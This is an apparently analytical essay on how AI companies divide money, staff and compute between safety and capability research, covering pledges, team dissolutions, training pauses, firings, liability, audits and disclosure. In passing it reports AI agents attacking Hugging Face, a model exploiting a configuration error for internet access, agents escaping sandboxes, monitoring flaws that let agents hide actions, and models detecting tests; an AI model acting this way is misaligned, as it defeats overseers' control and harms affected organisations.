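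It is hard to call 6 percent of research computing power small without a standard. It is well below the third of research budgets that some scientists have proposed, but that proposal covers both safety and ethical use, and computing power is only part of a budget. Some safety research also needs little computing power. Reading through a model's notes for signs of deception may take a researcher a week and almost no machine time, while one attempt at a better model can occupy thousands of chips. A company could have 15 percent of its researchers working on safety and use 6 percent of its research computing power for that work without denying them any they needed.

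Safety's share of research spending can also fall while the amount spent on it rises. If, for illustration, safety had received 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing power in the first half of 2025, worth $144 million, then by the first half of 2026 its share would have halved while the amount grew to two and a half times as much. Critics who cite the share and companies that cite the amount could both be citing correct figures. Whether people were safer would depend on whether the dangers had grown faster than the research.

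Even less evidence is available for other companies. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. The fall may reflect the growing importance of serving customers at OpenAI, although total spending may have grown enough for research to expand too. The estimates do not separate safety research from capability research.

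### What outsiders cannot measure

Anthropic's disclosures are better than most but still leave the main question open. The company treats its computing power as one shared pool and, as Tom's Hardware notes, does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. According to Gan, the company states in the filing that it plans and assesses computing power in total, not by individual workload. If so, its managers may not have a reliable long-run figure for safety, which would explain why they had to label a week's work to get a figure.

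Some costs can't be divided neatly between safety and capability. For example, a training run might cost $100 million and make a model both more capable and less likely to help criminals. Without the safety examples, it would have cost $95 million. Adding only the safety improvement to an existing model would have cost $20 million. An accountant could therefore defend attributing either 5 or 20 percent of the cost to safety. Gan includes whether safety work also advances capability among the things an auditor would have to check, and this is harder to establish than who used which machines.

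Staff time is just as hard to measure. A researcher who studies why a model makes mistakes may be doing safety research one day and product work the next, even though the work looks the same. Outsiders can count job titles but can't see how people spend their days, or how often managers move safety researchers to a product that is about to launch.

Companies also do private research on their own users. They have records of conversations, reports of safety failures and the results of internal tests. Strauss and colleagues note that independent researchers have to rely on incidents reported in the press and a few public collections of conversations. Even Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying conversations without exposing who took part, covered people who used the company's app but not business customers who built Claude into their own products. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company knows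 a great deal about the harm its products do or has avoided finding out.

A company could close part of this gap with fairly little effort. Anthropic has already labelled one week of computing work. If it did this every month, using a fixed definition and a separate category for work that serves both safety and capability, the trend would be much more informative than any count of papers. Outsiders would still have to trust the labels unless someone independent could check a sample of them against the work that was run.

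## Decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted

A company's priorities are easier to judge from a single decision in which it had to give up either a precaution or revenue than from its research spending. Much safety work helps the product or costs little, so a company may fund it for ordinary commercial reasons. Even full accounts of that spending therefore wouldn't show what the company does when safety becomes expensive.

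If a company takes a precaution that costs $50 million, it must value the precaution at that much or more, counting everything from conscience to fear of lawsuits. If it refuses, it values the precaution at less. A company that accepts one precaution at $50 million and refuses another at $200 million may be consistent, since it may value each at $100 million. Accounts of caution and neglect can therefore both be true of the same company, and interpreting them depends largely on what each precaution would have cost. Companies seldom publish that figure, so outsiders have to infer it from what the company gave up.

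### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all people combined. Keeping the promise would have been expensive, because OpenAI could have used the same chips to train or run products.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the company never came close to giving its Superalignment team that share, according to six people familiar with the team. Leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though its total use stayed far below the promised level. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker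 later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

It is harder to say what would have counted as keeping the promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, and suggested several readings. To see how far apart they are, imagine that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and that its supply doubled every year. The table gives the share of each year's supply that would go to alignment:

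| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 20 units in all, 17 of them in the last year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

If the New Yorker's figure is a share of OpenAI's whole supply, the team was on schedule only under the last reading, which few people who heard the announcement can have had in mind. OpenAI also pledged the compute to a problem rather than to a particular team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. When American senators asked about the pledge in 2024, the company described it as a multi-year commitment to "AI safety", which covers much more than superintelligence. The four years run until mid-2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time, though it could settle the dispute by publishing the figures.

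OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever and complained about computing power when he resigned. They wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Altman and Brockman may simply have thought the team's research was less useful than its leaders did.

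Office politics may also have played a part. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman's return. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips then got worse because it had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start, and if so, the quarrel can't fully explain them. The reports are decent evidence that the team got much less than the public had been led to expect, but weaker evidence that revenue was the reason.

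### Teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned the team's staff of about 25. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

Other safety teams at OpenAI have had similar histories. The company set up a Preparedness team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. It moved the team's first head to AI reasoning work the following summer, and his successor stepped down in 2025 to work on healthcare products. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, overseen by a committee with rotating leaders. OpenAI ended its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*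 (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president.

Keeping 25 people together would have cost OpenAI very little in salaries. A separate team is expensive mainly because it has its own claim on computing power and a leader whose job is to argue for it. Managers who dissolve the team remove that claim without refusing it, even if every researcher keeps working on safety.

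A respectable argument for merging safety and training teams is that a safety researcher inside the group that trains a model can change the training, whereas a separate team may hear of a problem too late. For example, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance played no part in its decision to launch the flattering update to GPT-4o. Holmes took the argument seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning supports keeping the teams separate, because someone responsible for both safety and capability will tend to favour whichever is easier to measure.

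OpenAI also dissolves teams that don't work on safety. In November 2026 it broke up its robotics team and spread the staff across research and product groups, saying this would speed up the work. Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, describes a company under pressure to rein in spending, with Altman urging employees to drop "side quests" before a possible sale of shares in early 2027. So dissolving a safety team isn't in itself a sign of hostility to safety. The robotics case supports the premise that expected returns guide what OpenAI studies, but it doesn't show how safety research has fared after the mergers. Judging that would require knowing what the 25 Superalignment researchers were working on a year later and how many chips they had.

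### Promises to pause

Several companies once promised to stop developing their models if the models came near specified levels of danger. Keeping such a promise costs little revenue while the danger is remote, but it may cost a great deal later. If profit guides these companies, they are likely to weaken their promises as their models become more capable.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Pausing without such a lead would have meant losing ground to them, so the change is what one would expect if competition leads companies to weaken their safety commitments.

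A company that cared only about safety might have made the same change, because a firm that slows down alone achieves fairly little in Gan's model. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a believable pledge can slow rivals too. Anthropic gave up any such influence when it withdrew its pledge. Nobody knows how much influence the pledge had, but Anthropic's rivals don't seem to have slowed down while it was in force.

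The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, found the same pattern elsewhere. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* summarises the institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers the risk that very capable systems escape human control.

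The institute has long demanded aggressive action on such dangers, and its reviewers included prominent researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The French developer Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers knew less about them. These are good reasons not to make much of the difference between a C and a C+. They matter less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old policy with the new one.

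However, a company that weakens a promise by dropping a rigid rule might still stop when it sees a serious danger. OpenAI did stop some of its training within weeks of the index.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI temporarily stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research computing clusters. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum.

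As OpenAI moved its paused work into more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, so for a while this work got usable machines before capability research did. The company also expanded its monitoring of models during training, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, or about a sixth of the combined total. Unlike a pause of a few weeks, this use of computing power continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitors on. It is a substantial commitment to safety, though most of it goes to supervision rather than producing new knowledge.

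OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training began again on 1 October with internet access barred. In the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says that it used the time to set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year.

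In October, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risk of losing control of AI, reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this.

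In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, after its models had broken into real organisations during tests. It moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

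OpenAI delayed its most valuable research and held back a finished product while its rivals were still releasing theirs. These decisions refute the crudest version of the claim, that a company never gives up revenue for safety. OpenAI cites the summer pause as proof that it will slow or stop when a risk is unacceptable, though it acknowledges that some research continued throughout it.

The timing of the pauses weakens them as evidence of caution. By the time OpenAI announced its summer pause, the industry knew about the attack on Hugging Face. A second attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, so the pause protected future revenue as well as the public. In terms of the $50 million example, the attack may have raised the value of the precaution to $150 million without anyone at the company caring more about safety than before. OpenAI counts 11 days from the start of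 the September pause to 1 October, so that pause began around 20 September, apparently before outsiders knew of the incident that caused it. The September pause is therefore better evidence of caution, though OpenAI was already under close scrutiny.

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a clean test of whether OpenAI puts safety before revenue, since OpenAI found the fault in its own testing. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A business that lets an agent work in its accounts would suffer first and would probably blame OpenAI. A harder test would be a model that customers like and that endangers only other people.

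A release decision also does not show how much a company spends on research, because the company can delay a model for a month and patch a fault without spending anything on finding out why it arose. Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers to security and reliability work is similarly ambiguous. Much of that work could pay for itself, since security protects trade secrets as well as keeping attackers out, and customers pay directly for reliability. Without knowing what the engineers were doing before, we cannot tell whether the move took anything from capability research.

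### What a resignation is evidence of

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's introduction of advertising. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. Heeding Hitzig's objection would have cost OpenAI its advertising income, but she objected to how the company earns money, which affects research only indirectly.

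Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so he was leaving capability research. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Coxon's departure is weak evidence of how Anthropic divides its research, because Hubinger stayed despite holding a similar view of the danger, and because Coxon was objecting to the speed of the whole industry.

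Former employees are not a random sample of a company's staff. Suppose 200 people work on safety at a company and 20 of them think it neglects the subject. Six of those 20 resign and publicly say why, while nine of the 180 contented staff leave for other jobs without commenting publicly. Every public statement from those who left is then critical, although nine tenths of the safety staff were content. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff left for competitors, and better offers may explain some of those moves.

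The sample could be biased in the other direction too. Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he was embarrassed by the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he would change it. But the clause gave unhappy people a financial reason to keep quiet, and some of Kahn's sources refused to be named because of it.

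Public statements by current employees partly correct for both problems. By September 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favour of pacing frontier AI, according to three former colleagues. The petition is much better evidence of widespread worry among remaining staff than any resignation is. But it concerns the speed of development, and someone could sign it while thinking that OpenAI spends enough on safety research.

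### Three dismissals and two accounts

The three former colleagues who gave that count are Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired from its safety and alignment staff at the start of October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, about the internal design of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent him disappearing messages on the messaging app Signal. The company dismissed all three a week later.

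Korbak and Balesni had been arguing that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Such an agreement would have been costly, because these designs may save a lot of computing power. Both had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which Korbak was the main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI has given no detailed reasons in public. What the researchers say they heard, and how they reply, comes from their posts and from a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

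| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported the one sensitive email she opened by mistake |

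All three deny leaking anything. The Information, a technology news site, had published an article on 1 September about a design in Astra that reveals less of its reasoning, and the researchers write that this article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being its source. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him because he had warned about monitoring for months, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote on X that the company had punished them for putting safety before its near-term interests, Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

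OpenAI rejects this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement from its research leaders, who wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. A spokeswoman told the Journal that nobody had approved the use of Signal, that this wasn't the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

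Outsiders can't check either account. Employers normally keep such matters private, but the researchers can't answer a charge that nobody has put in writing. OpenAI has good reason for secrecy, since a rival could copy a design that saves computing power. Anthropic, which has given METR's staff nearly the access an employee has, also forbids its own employees to tell them about model architectures. On the other hand, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a similar dispute in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document.

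The dismissals may also have had a more mundane cause. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as half wishing that the cause had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Since OpenAI hasn't said what the three did, the dismissals are weak evidence that it punishes safety research.

They are better evidence that commercial secrecy gets in the way of such research, whatever the motive. Outside experts can help with monitoring only if someone tells them how the models work, which is the information a company most wants to hide from competitors. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. OpenAI says it encourages both. If Korbak is right, safety research at the company has become harder without any change in its budget.

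The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR, but so far it hasn't. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo Research, another of the four, can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

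## Laws, audits and agreements that change what companies gain

A company can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, as several did with their promises to pause. Governments and rival companies could instead change what a company gains or loses by doing safety research. Holding a company liable for harm would give it more to gain from preventing that harm, and common rules and agreements would reduce what a careful company loses to its rivals. A company's legal form may affect how hard it pursues profit, and disclosure would show how it divides its research.

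### Liability for accidents

Liability law makes a company pay for harm that its products cause, so the company captures some of the value of preventing accidents.

Suppose research costing $30 million would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 to 1 percent. The expected saving to society is 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the research is worth doing. But a company that would have to pay for only 10 percent of the harm would expect to save just $10 million, so it would not fund the research. It would gain financially only if it had to pay for more than 30 percent of the harm.

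That share depends on the wording of the law, but also on how many victims win and how much courts award them. Victims have to trace their losses to a particular model, and many may never sue. If victims who suffered 40 percent of the losses win their cases, and courts award them half of what they lost, the company pays for 20 percent of the harm and still declines.

Liability works less well when a disaster would do more harm than the company can pay for. Suppose the harm would be $1 trillion and the company has $50 billion. Cutting the chance of the disaster by one percentage point saves society $10 billion on average, but it saves the company at most $500 million, because the company can't lose more than it has. It would still pay for the $30 million project, but it would refuse one that cost $600 million. It also gains no more from preventing this disaster than from preventing a $50 billion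 accident, so if the smaller accident is cheaper to prevent, the company will do that research instead.

Liability also doesn't reward a company for helping its rivals. Suppose five companies each run the original risk of a $10 billion accident, and one research project would halve that risk for all of them, saving society $500 million. Even a company that bore the full cost of its own accidents would gain only $100 million from the project, so it would not spend $150 million on it.

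The threat of lawsuits can also discourage research, because a company that has studied a danger is easier to sue for ignoring it. Courts could counter this by holding companies responsible for dangers they should have looked for. But judges would have to decide what a careful company would have investigated, and that is hard in a field this new.

There is some evidence that lawsuits change products. Character.AI added safety features after families sued it, though that doesn't show that it did more research. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two proposals in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, so nobody yet knows how companies would respond.

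### What compulsory insurance could repair

Compulsory insurance could help when a company is too small to pay for the harm it might do. A developer worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion in a $10 billion accident. The $30 million research project would reduce its expected loss by only $10 million, so it would decline the project even if the law held it fully responsible. If it had to carry insurance for the full $10 billion to operate, the premium would be $200 million before the research and $100 million after it, assuming the insurer charged only the expected loss. The developer would then save $100 million by spending $30 million, so it would go ahead.

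This works only if the insurer can tell that the research has lowered the risk. If it charges ten similar developers the same price, based on their average risk, one developer's research lowers its own premium by only $10 million. Insurers usually judge risk from past claims, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. They would have to rely on tests, which some models can now distinguish from real use.

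An insurer might pay for research that helps several companies. If one insurer covered all five companies in the earlier example, the shared project would reduce its expected payouts by $500 million, well over the $150 million cost. Competition would eventually force the insurer to pass much of that saving on to the developers, so it would have to recover its money fairly quickly.

Insurance helps less with the trillion-dollar disaster. At a 2 percent risk, full cover would cost at least $20 billion, and no insurer could be relied on to pay out a trillion dollars. If the law required $100 billion of cover, the developer with $50 billion would save up to $1.5 billion by cutting the risk by one percentage point: $1 billion in lower premiums, plus the $500 million it would save without insurance. The total is three times its earlier incentive but only 15 percent of the gain to society.

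### Audits and safety laws

A safety law that binds every frontier company mainly weakens the premise about rivalry, because a company that runs an expensive test is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to run one too. Audits could also raise the share of safety work's benefits that a company captures, because customers would have more reason to believe its safety claims.

Illinois was the first American state to require yearly outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether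 they comply.

Audits and most of the other duties listed in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* begin on 1 January 2028. A ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk begins a year earlier. The framework must also cover a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. This could create demand for research on controlling untrusted models, on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers.

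Illinois's penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. The higher figure is about 0.03 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing power in the first half of 2026. If skipping a test let a company release a model early and earn an extra $50 million, the fine alone wouldn't deter it. Bad publicity might, because companies must publish a summary of each audit.

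California's Senate Bill 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary system in which companies can ask independent verification organisations to assess their models. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405 that day, creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. Voluntary assessment helps careful companies prove their claims to customers, but careless companies can skip it.

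The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 200 times the highest fine in Illinois. A fine that size could change which projects are profitable if the company expects the Commission to impose it.

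OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). This fits the premise about rivalry, since a company may welcome a precaution that its competitors must also take. They may also have supported the bill because it required little that they weren't already doing. Critics of such laws suspect that large companies support them because they can afford the paperwork and new companies can't. The Illinois bill partly answers that criticism, because its revenue threshold spares smaller developers the heaviest duties.

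Congress could replace these state laws before the first Illinois audit. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules on audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring, the act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would override some state laws and require a judge's order to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

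### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois the company chooses and pays its own auditor. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* says the law includes standards to keep auditors free of financial conflicts of interest, and Anthropic's draft bill would forbid payment that depends on the result. Such rules prevent an auditor from earning a bonus for a favourable report, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again. An auditor that earns $2 million a year and expects to keep the client for ten years could lose $20 million by being too strict, even though no single fee depends on what it finds.

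The sums may be much larger than that. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The article is hostile to Anthropic and gives no source for the figure. It also objects that one of METR's funders has personal links to Anthropic's leadership, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. If that objection is fair, paying evaluators with donations instead of company fees would still leave some conflicts of interest.

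A regulator could weaken the link by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a fee charged to the whole industry. California's registry might also help if the state removed careless auditors from it, since a lenient auditor would then risk losing all its clients. An early version of AB 1405, summarised by machine in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, prohibited conflicts of interest and provided for reports of misconduct. Both approaches depend on officials being able to recognise bad audits, which takes much the same expertise as auditing well.

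### Research aimed at passing the audit

An auditor in Illinois will check a company against a framework that the company wrote. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine could face a penalty, while one that promises and runs only five complies. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. It limits how much they can leave out by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but they choose their own thresholds.

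TechNet, an industry group, told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments because there are no national standards. Detailed standards would make audits more consistent and stop companies from setting themselves easy targets. But if a standard covers biological weapons and hacking, a manager who has to pass the audit will assign people to those subjects, perhaps taking them off the search for dangers nobody has thought of. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict the same.

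Auditors could reduce the problem by changing their tests without warning, or by asking what a company has done to look for unknown faults. But when a search finds nothing, an auditor is no better than an employer at judging whether it was thorough. Audits are likely to increase spending on research into dangers that people already know how to test for, more than on open-ended research and interpretability.

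Some of the increase may also replace safety training that business customers now do themselves, as in Tsoy's model. A minimum standard for providers would then add less protection than it appears to.

### What companies could disclose

Disclosure would help test the premise that safety research receives less money, staff and computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far companies have handed AI research over to AI systems. The measures were designed for another purpose, but several would help show how a company divides its research.

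One measure is the number of researchers on each team, excluding people who build products or work in sales, marketing or law. The share of these researchers who work on safety would be more informative than the estimate that 3.4 percent of all employees do. Chan and colleagues think the numbers would be fairly easy to collect because personnel departments already keep them.

Another measure divides computing power among stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and service to customers. These categories don't separate safety from capability, since experiments on deception and on faster training would both count as experiments. If a company reported 25 percent for experiments and 5 percent for evaluation, safety research could account for anything from none to all of the combined 30 percent. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to label each job that researchers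 submit. The same software could also label each job's purpose as safety, capability or both.

They also propose reporting computing costs as a share of all research spending. Together with safety's share of staff and of computing power, this would give safety's share of the budget. Suppose computing power takes 80 percent of a research budget and staff take 20. If safety has 15 percent of the staff and 6 percent of the computing power, its share of the budget is

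0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 6% = 7.8%

A company could truthfully advertise the 15 percent, but the money would tell a different story.

Even the budget might be misleading as AI systems do more of the research. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research is harder to speed up than other research, because it is harder to tell whether safety has improved. If a company has 10 safety researchers and 90 others, and AI tools raise the safety team's output by 20 percent and double everyone else's, the safety team does the work of 12 people and the rest do the work of 180. Safety's share of output then falls from 10 to about 6 percent without anyone changing jobs. Companies could roughly estimate this effect by asking each team how much time the tools save. Chan and colleagues consider such surveys easy to run but subjective.

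Companies have commercial reasons not to disclose how they divide their computing power, because competitors could learn a lot about their plans. In 2024, many frontier companies stopped revealing how much they use for the first stage of training. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. This would protect secrets but hide differences between companies, since an industry average of 6 percent could come from one company at 12 percent and another at zero.

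Outsiders would also find it hard to check the figures. A company under pressure to raise its safety share could do so by relabelling the engineers who make its chatbot more accurate. And publishing the figures changes a company's incentives only if someone acts on them, for example by refusing to invest or work there. Customers would probably be the least likely to react, because they get only part of the benefit.

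### Whether a company's legal form affects its research

Some founders tried to limit the profit motive through their company's legal form, on the premise that companies choose research by its expected return. A non-profit has no shareholders to pay. A public benefit corporation has them, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025.

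OpenAI shows how the need for capital can change a company's form. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless the company restructured. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has 26 percent of the business, and Microsoft has 27 percent. OpenAI says the foundation can still appoint and remove the directors of the business, so its smaller stake isn't necessarily the loss of control that Gioino takes it to be.

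OpenAI changed its mission statement around the time of the restructuring. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, it described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profits at Tufts University, argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it. OpenAI says the new wording does not change its goal.

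The missing word "safely" got most of the attention, but the missing phrase about financial return is more relevant to the claim about profit. Neither omission is strong evidence that the research changed. OpenAI had used almost the same mission as the new one in its public charter since 2018, while its tax filings still contained the older wording, and people rarely choose experiments based on a tax filing.

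The companies' conduct suggests that their legal form has had little effect. OpenAI was still under non-profit control when its Superalignment team ran short of computing power. The non-profit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation when it dropped its pledge to pause. Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company, publishes a good deal of safety research.

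These cases don't rule out a smaller effect. An ordinary company might have dropped the same promises sooner, and a public purpose gives directors some protection from shareholders who object to spending on safety. But the public generally can't sue to enforce that purpose, and the purpose doesn't specify how much safety research is enough. A fair test would compare safety's share of OpenAI's research before and after the restructuring. OpenAI hasn't published those figures, and the attack on Hugging Face the following year would make it hard to tell whether the new legal form caused any change.

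### Agreements to slow down

A binding agreement between rivals would directly address the premise about rivalry, because a company that slowed down would know the others were slowing down too. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for this in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he wants to slow development, not halt it, so that companies have time to test and safeguard their best models before releasing them or using them to build the next ones. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with access like an employee's, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call the same day. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also called for slower development.

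The outside evaluators are the only step that companies have begun to take. Coordination is harder, partly because "slower" could mean several things. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares possible rules, most of them from the AI Futures Project:

| Rule | What the company has to do | What others have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with sales continuing | Use all its computing power to serve customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
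| Pause, with safety research | Move computing power from capability to safety research | That the work really is safety research |
| Minimum shares | Give customers at least 70% and published safety research at least 25% | How the company classifies its work |
| Older research tools | Do capability research only with models from nine months earlier | Which models its researchers use |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of catastrophe below 1% a month | The risk itself |

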